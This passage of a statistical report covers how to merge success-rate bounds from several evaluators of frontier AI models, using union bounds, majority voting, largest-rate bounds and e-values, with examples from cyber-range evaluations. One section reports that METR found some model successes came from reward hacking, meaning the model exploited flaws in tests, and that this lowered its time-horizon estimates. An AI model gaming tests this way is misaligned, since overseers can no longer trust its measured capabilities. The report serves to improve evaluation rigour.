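The conclusion also depends on the fact that a single report cannot support a bound below 0.99%. Suppose the rule merged three matching reports of 0.99% into a bound of 0.9%, and all three reports came from the same set of 300 attempts. If the true rate were 0.95%, that set would have no successes 5.7% of the time, so the merged bound would be wrong more often than the permitted 5%. Any other bound below 0.99% has the same problem, because a true rate between that bound and 0.99% would break the guarantee.

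If the aggregator knew that the evaluators' 900 combined attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.33%, rather than the 0.99% obtained without any assumption about dependence.

The argument covers only reports that match. Reports that differ may still come from the same data, since one-sided and two-sided limits differ even when the runs are the same. A rule that is valid for duplicate reports may also be invalid under other kinds of dependence, because duplication is not always the worst case. Gasparin and Ramdas show that if an aggregator keeps the values contained in at least two of three 95% intervals, the error level is 5% when the intervals are identical but can reach 7.5% under another pattern of dependence.

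A guarantee for arbitrary dependence must cover the case where three evaluators submit the same runs, even though real evaluators are unlikely to do this. In the GPT-5.5 evaluations, for example, AISI, Irregular and CAISI each did their own testing. But an aggregator who rules out shared runs has made an assumption about dependence. Separate runs can also produce identical results. If a model either always solves or always fails each task, evaluators who use the same tasks will get the same results.

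The objection does give an aggregator a reason to want a less demanding guarantee, perhaps one that assumes something weaker than full independence. It also shows why it is worth finding out how much the evaluators' attempts overlap. If two evaluators each had 300 failures and shared 270 of those attempts, they would have 330 distinct attempts between them and a bound of 0.90%. If they shared none and their results were independent, the bound would be 0.50%. An aggregator who knows nothing about the overlap has to use 0.99%.

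## Whether the evaluators bound the same rate

Most of the calculations for several evaluators have assumed that they all measure the same success rate and differ only by chance, which may not be true in practice. AISI's 66.7% and Irregular's 26% for GPT-5.5 come from different tasks, so both can be right, and a figure between them would describe neither set of tasks. Even with identical tasks, two evaluators measure different rates if one gives the model more tokens or better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". An aggregator therefore has to decide which rate the merged bound is for before choosing a merging rule.

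### One rate, the largest rate or every rate

On its cyber tasks, AISI found that success rates rise by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubles. It gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On this pattern the rate at 10 million would be 17.5%. Suppose three evaluators use these three budgets, make 1,000 independent attempts each, and see exactly the expected number of successes:

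| Token budget | True success rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| 50 million | 30% | 32.5% |

A bound on a *common rate* treats the three reports as measurements of one number, but the setups here do not share a single rate. A bound on the *largest rate* covers whichever tested setup is most dangerous, here the one with a rate of 30%. A bound on *every rate* consists of three bounds, one per setup, that all hold together with 95% confidence. A developer might want this last kind if it planned to sell access with different token limits to different customers.

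Rules that assume a common rate fail badly for the other two targets. One such rule is to widen each bound to allow for three chances of error and then publish the lowest, which here would be 6.7%. This is less than a quarter of the true rate at 50 million tokens, even though all three evaluators did their work correctly. Pooling the 3,000 attempts gives an observed rate of 17.5%, which is also far too low for an attacker with the largest budget.

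### How the setup changes the measured rate

The token budget greatly affects scores on some tests. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%. That figure probably refers to the average number of attack steps completed, the measure in AISI's charts, so it does not convert directly into a success rate. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with budgets well beyond the usual. On a programming benchmark and a medical one, the gain was only 0.3 points. They used the same attempts to calculate the score at each budget, so the differences cannot be due to a luckier set of attempts.

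The software around the model, or scaffold, also affects the pass rate. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, with the model and tasks held fixed. On the harder of its two levels, Claude Opus scored 84% with the best scaffold and 56% with the worst. Hardware can matter too. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, though it has not measured the effect formally. A developer can avoid this by running its tests on dedicated machines, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

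Evaluators can also get different rates from identical runs by scoring them differently. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three estimates:

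| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Each interval accounts for sampling error under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. Two evaluators who had the same runs but scored cheating differently would be estimating different quantities.

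The definition of success also matters. OpenAI counts a scenario in its own cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15. If a model had a 10% chance of success on each independent trial, it would pass a scenario 81% of the time. AISI's "1 in 10" and OpenAI's "pass" could therefore describe the same ability.

### Two counts for "The Last Ones"

OpenAI's April system card reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, while AISI's May post reports three of ten. The published details do not show that the setup caused this difference. Both documents describe a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI had access to a representative launch checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and to another with reduced refusals, and the card does not specify which was used for the ten attempts. The two results may come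 from different checkpoints, but the difference could also be due to chance. If all 20 attempts were independent and had the same success rate, four successes would be split between the two sets of ten at least as unevenly as one and three 58% of the time.

The evidence of a checkpoint effect is better for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence alone, since chance would produce a gap that large 37% of the time if the checkpoints were equally capable, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done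 before. Both checkpoints had the same name, so an aggregator who matched reports by model name would have combined their results.

### The largest rate needs no correction

An aggregator can bound the largest rate by publishing the highest of the evaluators' upper bounds. If each bound has an error level of α, so does the merged one, however the evaluators' errors are related. The proof is short:

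1. Call the true rates r₁, …, r_K and the upper bounds U₁, …, U_K. Each bound is too low, meaning Uᵢ < rᵢ, with probability at most α.
2. Let j be the evaluator whose setup has the largest true rate. Nobody knows who this is, but it is the same evaluator in every repetition.
3. If the highest bound is below the largest rate, then every bound is below it, including evaluator j's own. So Uⱼ < rⱼ.
4. By step 1, this happens with probability at most α.

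The argument uses only evaluator j's error level, so it holds however the evaluations depend on each other. In this report's opening example, with upper bounds of 0.6%, 1% and 1.5%, the aggregator can state with 95% confidence that none of the three rates exceeds 1.5%. Although the result is just the highest bound, this target requires all three evaluations, because the aggregator would know nothing about the other two setups without theirs.

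The error level may be much lower than α, but an aggregator can't assume that it is. Suppose three evaluators each make 300 independent attempts. If all three true rates are 1% and the evaluators are independent, the merged bound is too low only about once in 8,500 repetitions. If one rate is 1% and the other two are zero, those two evaluators always report 0.99%, and the merged bound is too low 4.9% of the time. Independence hardly helps in the second case because only one evaluator has a dangerous setup to find.

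Statisticians call this method an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980), a report that preceded a 1982 journal paper, uses the example of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for properties like strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The null hypothesis, that at least one property falls short, is a union of nine possibilities. The buyer rejects it only when all nine tests reject, which is the intersection of their rejection regions. Berger proved that the chance of accepting a substandard fabric is at most α, and that under mild conditions the maximum is exactly α. The worst case is a fabric that narrowly fails one standard and easily meets the rest, like the model with one dangerous setup.

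Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, apply the idea to several methods of measuring the same variable, which is similar to having several evaluators. They warn that such tests often have low power. If the threshold is 1% and three evaluators make 300 attempts each, the model passes only if none of them sees a success. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% in every setup would pass one evaluation 74% of the time, but all three only 41% of the time if they are independent.

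Their more powerful tests do not solve the aggregator's problem. One of them, for two independent evaluators, also certifies the model when both p-values fall in the same band, such as 0.05 to 0.10 or 0.10 to 0.15, up to 0.50. Oddly, p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 pass while 0.01 and 0.07 fail. The test is also unsafe without independence. If both reports came from the same runs, the p-values would always be equal, and the error level could reach 50%.

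### What the largest-rate bound costs

A small evaluation can determine the merged bound. If two evaluators each see no successes in 300 attempts and a third sees none in 20, the bounds are 0.99%, 0.99% and 13.9%, and the aggregator must publish 13.9%. A report with no usable figure, such as CAISI's on GPT-5.5, makes the merged bound useless. A developer would have a reason to exclude small evaluators, even though their work could only add information.

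The aggregator can leave out an evaluator whose setup cannot have the largest rate. For example, two evaluators might use the same tasks, model and scaffold, and differ only in how long they let each attempt run. The rate with the longer limit is then at least as high, provided that an early success still counts. McFadyen and colleagues observed models on the medical benchmark replacing a good answer with a worse one, so scoring only the last answer could reverse the order. The aggregator should settle such exclusions before seeing the results, because dropping whichever evaluator has the highest bound would break the guarantee.

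The largest rate can also understate an attacker's success, because attackers can use more than one setup. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without making it better overall. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model solves five with one scaffold and five different ones with another. The larger rate is 5%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 10%.

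Bounding every rate at once covers this attacker, because the chance that at least one setup succeeds is at most the sum of the rates. This requires a correction, since any of the K bounds could be too low. With three evaluators, each bound needs an error level of 0.05/3 instead of 0.05. For 300 attempts without a success, this raises each bound from 0.99% to 1.36%, and the three bounds sum to 4.1%.

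### Why alarming claims need a correction

The method does not work in reverse, with the highest of several lower bounds. Suppose each evaluator publishes a 95% *lower* bound, and the aggregator uses the highest to claim that at least one setup has a rate that high. If all the true rates are equal, this claim is wrong whenever any evaluator's lower bound is too high, so its error level can reach K × α. With ten evaluators, the error level would be 40% if their errors were independent and up to 50% if they were not.

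The evaluator with the largest true rate stays the same over repetitions, but the evaluator with the highest lower bound changes and is often the one who happened to see the most successes. A reassuring claim can be wrong only if the evaluator with the largest true rate errs, whereas an error by any evaluator can cause a false alarm. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* call a procedure that can raise an alarm on any one of several results a union-intersection test. A familiar example is the two-sided t-test, which rejects if the result is too high or too low and therefore normally allows each side only half the error level.

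For three evaluators with 95% one-sided bounds, the error levels are:

| Claim | Figure used | Error level without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| No setup has a rate above this | highest upper bound | at most 5% |
| Each setup's rate is below its own bound | all three upper bounds | up to 15% |
| The common rate is below this | lowest upper bound | up to 15% |
| At least one setup has a rate above this | highest lower bound | up to 15% |

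The aggregator can restore the 5% level in the last three rows by asking each evaluator for an error level of α/K. This correction lowers each bound by an amount that depends on the evidence, but with three evaluators it would rarely hide a strong result. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.51%, which falls to 0.17% after the correction. Six successes in ten give a bound of 30.4%, which falls to 24.2%.

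### When intervals do not overlap

The aggregator can use two-sided intervals to check whether the evaluators bound a common rate. If they do, the intersection of the intervals can be empty only when at least one interval excludes that rate, which happens with probability at most K × α. The aggregator can therefore reject the common-rate assumption when the intersection is empty. With three 95% intervals, the false-alarm rate is at most 15%. To hold it to 5%, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%.

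The real false-alarm rate is usually far below the guaranteed maximum of 10%. It is about 0.6% for two independent evaluators with normally distributed errors and equally wide 95% intervals. So a conflict between intervals is quite strong evidence that something differs, but the test is also bad at finding differences. One success in ten attempts has an exact two-sided interval of 0.3% to 44.5%. Eight successes in ten give 44.4% to 97.5%, which still overlaps, so a second evaluator would need nine successes to contradict the first.

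Reports that give only upper bounds can't conflict. An upper bound of 0.6% means an interval from 0 to 0.6%, which overlaps with any other interval that starts at zero. The three bounds in the opening example would look compatible even if the true rates differed by a factor of ten. An aggregator who wants to check for conflicts has to ask for lower limits too.

When the evaluators' intervals share no common value, the aggregator should ask the evaluators about their checkpoints, budgets, scaffolds and scoring rules. Widening the intervals until they meet would hide a sign that the evaluators may have bounded different rates. If their setups match, an interval may have missed the true rate by chance, or an evaluator may have used a method whose intervals miss too often, such as the normal approximation near 0 or 100%.

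### Why a majority should not overrule a success

Two evaluators might each see no successes in 300 attempts, while a third, with a better scaffold, sees 30 in 300. The first two would have upper bounds of 0.99%, and the third would have a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. Voting keeps the values that most of the intervals contain, so it would put the rate below 1%. This is reasonable if all three evaluators measured the same rate, since one of the three intervals may not contain it. But if the question is whether the model has the capability, the 30 successes show that it does, and the other two results show only that weaker setups failed to elicit it.

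Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, follows this reasoning in an index of model capabilities. When it has several scores for a model on one benchmark from different settings, it keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It does not combine versions released on different days, even if they have the same name.

The objection to taking the highest figure is that the lone success behind it may be false. Reward hacking, contaminated tasks or a faulty scoring program could produce it, and the merged bound would then come from the worst-run evaluation. This is a good reason to examine the successes, but voting is a poor way to do so because it rejects real ones along with false ones. METR's procedure is more useful. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes flagging suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual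 checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. An aggregator without transcripts can't repeat this, but can ask the evaluator whether anyone reviewed the successes and how many they disallowed.

### When a common rate is reasonable

Evaluators bound the same rate if they draw tasks from the same population, test the same checkpoint, and use the same scaffold, budget and scoring rule. Separate random samples from one large collection would be better than a shared set of tasks, because the evaluators would still bound the same rate but wouldn't share the same sampling errors.

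The assumption is most plausible for simple tests. Epoch AI compared its own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the scores developers had reported. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the top models it tested. The rates could still have differed, but a question-and-answer test leaves much less room for differences than a long hacking task. Epoch AI considers the effect of the scaffold huge in tests of agents.

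An aggregator may also be able to justify a limit on how much the evaluators' rates differ. If no evaluator's rate is more than d below some reference rate, adding d to each upper bound gives K valid bounds on the reference rate, and the rules for a common rate apply again. On the programming benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues tested, nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 points on average. Setting d to 0.3 points would make little difference to a bound of 30%, but it would raise the running example's bound from 0.99% to 1.29%.

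## Merging one interval per evaluator by the union bound or by voting

Suppose the evaluators all bound the same rate, and each publishes one interval with error level α. An aggregator can keep the rates contained in all the intervals, in most of them, or in at least one. A stricter requirement gives a narrower merged interval but a weaker guarantee.

### The union bound

The strictest option is the intersection, which consists of the rates that all K intervals contain. For upper bounds, it runs from zero to the lowest of them. The intersection misses the true rate whenever at least one interval does, and the union bound limits the chance of that without any assumption about dependence:

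1. Let N be the number of intervals that miss the true rate in one repetition of all the evaluations.
2. Each interval misses with probability at most α, so the expected value of N is at most K × α. Expected values add up in this way whether or not the errors are related.
3. Every repetition with a miss contributes at least 1 to the average of N, and no repetition contributes less than 0. The chance of at least one miss is therefore no greater than the expected value of N.
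4. So the intersection misses the true rate with probability at most K × α.

The intersection of K intervals, each with coverage of at least 1 − α, has coverage of at least 1 − K × α, which is only 85% for three 95% intervals. In the opening example, with upper bounds of 0.6%, 1% and 1.5%, the aggregator can publish 0.6%, but only as an 85% bound. With 20 evaluators reporting 95% intervals, the guarantee falls to zero.

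To keep 95% coverage with K evaluators, each evaluator has to use an error level of α/K, which for three evaluators means a 98.3% interval. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (Lin, 2026) gives an example with two 97.5% intervals, from −1.3 to 0.6 and from −0.4 to 1.4. Their intersection, from −0.4 to 0.6, is a valid 95% interval and is little more than half as wide as either input.

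The aggregator can split the error α unequally among the evaluators, as long as it sets the shares in advance. Suppose three evaluators plan 1,000, 300 and 100 attempts, and none of them sees a success. With equal shares, the merged bound is the largest evaluator's 98.3% bound, 0.41%. If the aggregator had given that evaluator an error level of 0.04 and the others 0.005 each, the merged bound would be 0.32%, compared with 0.30% for the largest evaluator's own 95% bound.

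### How much wider the intervals become

A normal interval extends z standard errors on each side of the observed rate, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.39 for 98.3%. With three evaluators, each interval is therefore 1.22 times as wide. The zero-success bound is roughly ln(1/α)/n, so replacing α with α/K multiplies it by about ln(K/α)/ln(1/α).

| Evaluators | Confidence level each must use | Normal interval widens by | Zero-success bound grows by | Bound after 0 successes in 300 |
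|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 0.99% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.36% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.52% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 1.43 | 1.77 | 1.75% |

The cost rises slowly with the number of evaluators. Even with 100 of them, the two factors would be only 1.78 and 2.54.

If three evaluators each see no successes in 300 attempts, the union bound gives a merged bound of 1.36%, which is worse than the 0.99% that any one of them could have published alone. The duplicate-data argument already ruled out merged bounds below 0.99%, and the union bound doesn't reach even that limit. It does better when the evaluators' results differ, because the intersection then cuts off the ends of each interval. In Lin's simulations, a single 95% interval was 0.86 units wide. Merging many intervals by the union bound gave an average width of 0.55 under weak dependence and 0.88 under much stronger dependence.

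### Why the published 95% intervals are not enough

The union bound requires a 98.3% bound from each of three evaluators, which readers can't calculate from a published 95% bound alone. For example, an evaluator with no successes in 300 attempts and another with 3 successes in 780 would both publish a 95% bound of 0.99%. At 98.3% confidence, the first evaluator's bound is 1.36% and the second's is 1.19%.

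An aggregator who knows the counts can calculate the wider bounds directly. Without the counts, the aggregator must assume how fast the bound rises with the confidence level. For low rates, an exact bound rises fastest when there were no successes. So if three evaluators are known to have used the exact method, multiplying each bound by 1.37 is safe. In the opening example, this turns the lowest bound, 0.6%, into a 95% merged bound of 0.82%.

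No such factor exists for an unknown method. Gasparin and Ramdas point out that some statistical procedures are tuned to a particular error level, so even the person who ran one may not have intervals at other levels.

The simplest solution is to ask the evaluators for bounds at several confidence levels. They already have the data to calculate these, and the extra bounds reveal nothing more about the content of the tasks. If the number of evaluators, K, is settled before testing starts, each could publish the 1 − α/K bound alongside the usual 95% one.

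### Publishing the second-lowest bound, or the third

An aggregator who finds 85% too weak can publish a higher bound from the list. The j-th lowest of K upper bounds is too low only if at least j of the bounds are too low (N ≥ j). By Markov's inequality, which generalises the third step of the proof above, a non-negative quantity reaches j with probability at most its expected value divided by j. The error level is therefore at most K × α/j, which gives the union bound when j = 1.

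| Bound published, from 95% inputs | Guaranteed coverage, K = 3 | Guaranteed coverage, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (j = 1) | 85% | 75% |
| Second-lowest (j = 2) | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Third-lowest (j = 3) | 95% | 91.7% |
| Fourth-lowest (j = 4) | | 93.8% |
| Highest (j = 5) | | 95% |

In the opening example, 0.6% is an 85% bound, 1% is a 92.5% bound and 1.5% is a 95% bound. If the inputs are the upper ends of equal-tailed two-sided 95% intervals, each has an error level of only 2.5% as an upper bound, and the guaranteed confidence levels rise to 92.5%, 96.25% and 97.5%.

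The rule goes back to *Das maximale signifikanzniveau des Tests* (Rüger, 1978), which covers the case where a researcher rejects a hypothesis whenever at least k of n tests do. Rüger found the smallest upper bound on the probability of a wrong rejection, including for tests with different error levels, and showed that the bound stays the same if "at least k" becomes "exactly k".

Lin gives a simple construction that attains the bound when the levels are equal. With three evaluators and j = 2, suppose that two evaluators, chosen at random, publish bounds that are too low in 7.5% of repetitions, and that none do in the rest. Each evaluator then errs in 5% of repetitions, which is consistent with a 95% confidence level. The second-lowest bound is too low in the full 7.5%, so the 92.5% guarantee can't be improved without assuming something about dependence.

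### Choosing which bound to publish

To get 95% coverage from the j-th lowest bound, each evaluator has to report at an error level of j × α/K. A higher j needs less widening but discards the lowest bounds, and the better choice depends on how much the results differ. The table compares the options for three evaluators, assuming that the bounds in the opening example also came from tests without successes:

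| Rule, fixed in advance | Confidence level of the inputs | Merged 95% bound, three reports of 0 in 300 | Merged 95% bound, opening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 98.3% | 1.36% | 0.82% |
| Middle | 96.7% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Highest | 95% | 0.99% | 1.50% |
| Hommel's method | 97.3%, 98.2% and 99.1% | 1.19% | 0.94% |

An aggregator who picks the best of the first three rows after seeing the results loses the guarantee. Hommel's method allows for this choice. It divides each error level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, then tries every j and takes the lowest result. With K evaluators, the sum continues to 1/K. The method comes second or third in both columns of the table, so it is a reasonable default for an aggregator who can't predict whether the results will agree.

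Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, prove that no rule that merges p-values, treats the evaluators alike and is valid under arbitrary dependence can beat the best choice of j made with hindsight. For three reports of no successes in 300 attempts, the merged upper bound from such a rule therefore cannot be below 0.99%, the same limit as in the duplicate-data argument. For the opening example, it cannot be below 0.82%.

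A rule that treats the evaluators differently can do better than publishing the highest bound. The aggregator could choose one evaluator before any results are in and publish that evaluator's 95% bound, whatever the others find. This bound is never above the highest one and has the same guarantee, so Vovk and colleagues call merging by the maximum p-value, which is equivalent to publishing the highest bound, "obviously useless". Their judgement applies when the evaluators are all bounding the same rate, not when the aim is to bound the largest of several rates.

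Naming one evaluator makes it hard to justify paying for the other two, but it is a useful baseline because it uses the published interval without widening it and needs no other information. A merging method for a common rate should give the aggregator something this baseline doesn't, such as protection against a faulty evaluator or a chance of a lower bound.

Qin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Data-light Uncertainty Set Merging with Admissibility*, study rules that use only the intervals and their stated levels. When the levels are equal, they prove that only one symmetric rule without randomness is admissible, meaning that no other valid rule always gives a result inside that rule's result. For three 95% intervals and a 95% target, the admissible rule keeps every rate that at least one interval contains. This gives 1.5% in the opening example, and an aggregator who must treat the evaluators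 alike can improve on it only with more information or a weaker guarantee.

### Majority voting

Majority voting applies the same idea to two-sided intervals. Gasparin and Ramdas keep every rate that more than half of the intervals contain. The vote misses the true rate only if at least half of the intervals do, so Markov's inequality gives

P(the vote misses) = P(N ≥ K/2) ≤ (K × α)/(K/2) = 2α.

The merged interval therefore has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, however many evaluators there are. If the input intervals have 95% coverage, the merged interval has at least 90%. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2025) present a proof that averages all-or-nothing e-values, one for each interval. Each e-value equals 1/α if its interval excludes the rate and 0 otherwise.

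When K is odd, the intervals can't split evenly between hits and misses, so the vote fails only if at least (K + 1)/2 of them miss. This lowers the maximum error to 2αK/(K + 1), which at α = 5% is 7.5% for three evaluators and 8.3% for five. With two evaluators, more than half means both, so the vote gives the intersection of their intervals. For an odd number of upper bounds, the vote gives their median.

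GPT-5.5's attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack, with their conflicting counts of 1, 2 and 3 successes in ten, provide an example with real numbers. Suppose that all three counts refer to one rate and that each is a sound set of ten independent attempts. The exact 95% intervals are then:

| Successes in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% |

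The intersection runs from 6.7% to 44.5%, with guaranteed coverage of only 85%. The majority vote keeps every rate that lies in at least two intervals. It runs from 2.5% to 55.6%, with guaranteed coverage of 92.5%. Since the counts are available, the aggregator can also recalculate each interval at 96.7% confidence. The vote then runs from 2.0% to 58.2%, with guaranteed coverage of 95%. These guarantees hold even if some attempts appear in more than one count, whereas pooling the counts as 6 successes in 30 would require all 30 attempts to be different.

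### The width of the majority vote

Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the majority vote is never wider than the widest input interval. The idea is to stretch every interval around its midpoint until all are as wide as the widest, which can only add rates to the vote. Now sort the intervals by midpoint. Because they have equal widths, the ones that contain a given rate are next to each other in the list. If more than half of them contain it, the middle interval must be among them. So the whole vote fits inside one interval of the maximum width. (For an even number, it fits inside the overlap of the two middle ones.)

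Voting also needs less widening than the union bound to keep 95% coverage. With three evaluators, voting requires normal input intervals to be 1.09 times as wide, and this factor never exceeds 1.14 however many evaluators there are. The union bound requires a factor of 1.43 with ten evaluators.

Voting can still give a wider interval than a simpler method. Gasparin and Ramdas give the example of three nested intervals of widths 10, 8 and 3. Voting returns the interval of width 8, but picking one of the three at random would give an average width of 7 and keep the original coverage. Voting can also lose the benefit of an unusually precise input. Ramdas and Wang used four algorithms to predict symptom scores for people with Parkinson's disease and merged the prediction intervals by voting. The merged interval was 29.5 points wide on average, while the best algorithm's own interval was 13.3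 points wide with almost the same coverage.

If the intervals have no rate in common, the set chosen by voting may be split into two separate pieces or be empty. An empty set always misses the true rate, so its probability is at most 2α.

### When the vote errs most often

In the worst case for an odd number of evaluators, either every interval contains the true rate or a bare majority miss it. With three evaluators, this is Lin's construction again, in which each of the three pairs misses together in 2.5% of repetitions.

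Something close to this pattern could arise when evaluators share tasks. Suppose that evaluators A and B both use tasks from one supplier, B and C from a second, and A and C from a third. Each supplier's batch may be misleading, independently of the others, and a misleading batch makes both evaluators who use it err. If each evaluator errs 5% of the time, each batch must be misleading about 2.5% of the time. The vote fails whenever any batch is misleading, which happens in 7.4% of repetitions. This is close to the worst case for three evaluators, even though the batches are independent.

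If the evaluators' errors are independent, two or more of three 95% intervals miss the true value only 0.7% of the time. In one simulation, Gasparin and Ramdas merged intervals from ten organisations with 100 observations each. The intervals merged by voting had measured coverage that rounded to 100%, even when nearly every organisation shared 90% of its observations with another. But the input intervals were unusually conservative, with those labelled 90% covering the true value almost 99% of the time, so this is weak evidence about intervals whose coverage matches their label.

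### Weights and random order

Voting can give some evaluators more influence than others. The aggregator assigns the evaluators weights that add up to 1 and keeps each rate for which the intervals containing it have a combined weight above 1/2. The error level is still at most 2α. Planned sample size would be a sensible basis for the weights because the aggregator can know it before testing starts.

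Gasparin and Ramdas require that the weights not depend on the intervals. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the intervals could give all the weight to the lowest upper bound, which can be wrong 15% of the time with three evaluators.

With only three evaluators, weights make little difference. If one evaluator has more than half of the weight, it decides alone, which is the same as choosing one evaluator in advance. If each has less than half, any two outweigh the third, and the result is the same as an equal vote. Weights are more useful with five evaluators. For example, if one evaluator has a weight of 1/3 and the other four have 1/6 each, a rate is kept if the first evaluator and at least two others support it, or if all four others do.

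Another refinement is to shuffle the intervals, take a majority vote after adding each one, and keep only the rates that win every vote. Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the resulting set is never larger than the set from an ordinary majority vote and still has coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

For three evaluators, however, this is less of an improvement than it seems, because it is the same as discarding one evaluator at random and intersecting the other two intervals. A rate has to be in the first interval to win the first vote and in both of the first two to win the second, and the third interval can't then remove it. The method's guarantee is 90%, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary vote of three.

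Gasparin and Ramdas also describe a random threshold that restores the full 1 − α coverage. The aggregator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps every rate that lies in more than that fraction of the intervals. With three upper bounds, this means publishing the lowest, middle or highest with equal probability, which is the same as picking an evaluator at random.

Any randomized method gives a developer an incentive to repeat the draw until the result is favourable. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend the non-random versions when people are involved in the analysis, as they clearly are in a safety case. Holding the draw in public before the results come in would prevent repeats, but the developer would still have to defend a bound that depended partly on chance.

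### When a 95% interval covers less than 95%

All of these guarantees depend on the inputs' true error levels, which may be higher than the stated ones. If evaluator k has a true error level of αₖ and a weight of wₖ, Gasparin and Ramdas show that the weighted vote misses with probability at most twice the weighted average of the true levels, 2 × (w₁α₁ + … + w_Kα_K). This bound holds even if the aggregator doesn't know the true levels, but the aggregator can't calculate it without them.

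Suppose two of three evaluators publish sound 95% intervals, while the third's nominal 95% interval covers only 85%. With equal weights, the average error level is 8.3%, so the vote's error is at most twice that, or 16.7%, and its coverage is at least 83.3%.

A direct argument gives a better figure for three evaluators. The vote fails only if at least two intervals miss, and at least one of those must belong to a sound evaluator. The chance that either sound evaluator errs is at most 10%, so the vote's coverage is at least 90%. The argument makes no use of the third evaluator's error level and would still work if that interval always missed. For upper bounds, it gives the following guarantees:

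| Bound published | All three sound | One really covers 85% | One is always too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 85% | 75% | 0% |
| Middle | 92.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Highest | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Protection against a bad evaluator is the best reason to vote instead of using the union bound. With three evaluators, one who publishes far too low a bound, through carelessness or to please the developer, sets the lowest bound but can't move the middle one outside the range of the two sound ones. The highest bound is even safer against bounds that are too low, but a single evaluator with a very high bound can make it useless. With five evaluators, the vote's guarantee falls from 91.7% to 90% if one is always wrong, and to 85% if two are.

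Voting offers much less protection if all the evaluators use the same flawed method. If three evaluators each had the 7.5% average error rate of normal intervals on tests with 100 questions, the guarantees for the lowest, middle and highest bounds would fall to 77.5%, 88.8% and 92.5%. Switching to another common method may not help. In the simulations behind the 7.5% figure, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the evaluator's own data, also contained the true value too rarely on small tests, as did normal intervals with a standard correction for related questions.

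The problem is worst at low rates. With 21 tasks and a true rate of 5%, each evaluator has a 34% chance of publishing a normal interval with zero width. Even if the evaluators are independent, at least two of three would publish such an interval 27% of the time, and the majority vote would then give a success rate of exactly zero. Under the worst dependence, this could happen in 51% of repetitions. An aggregator that has the counts can avoid this by replacing the normal intervals with exact ones before merging.

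## Merging by averaging e-values

The union bound and voting consider only whether each interval contains a given rate, so they treat a rate just outside an interval the same as one far outside it. An e-value measures how strongly the data count against a rate. An aggregator can average e-values from several evaluators without knowing how their errors are related.

### A bet against a hypothesis

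An e-value can be understood as the payout of a bet. Suppose someone claims that a model's success rate is at least 1%. A sceptic pays the claimant one dollar for a contract that pays out only if the model fails all 300 attempts in a test. If the rate is exactly 1%, this happens with probability 4.9%, so a payout of $20.39 makes the bet fair. If the rate is 2%, the sceptic gets back only about five cents on average. So the claimant doesn't lose money on average if the claim is true. If the model fails every time, the sceptic has turned one dollar into $20.39, which is evidence against the claim.

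An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Like a small p-value, a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang use the betting picture to explain that an e-value corresponds to a bet the sceptic chose before seeing the data, while a p-value corresponds to the best bet the sceptic could have chosen in hindsight. An e-value of 20 is therefore stronger evidence than a p-value of 1/20.

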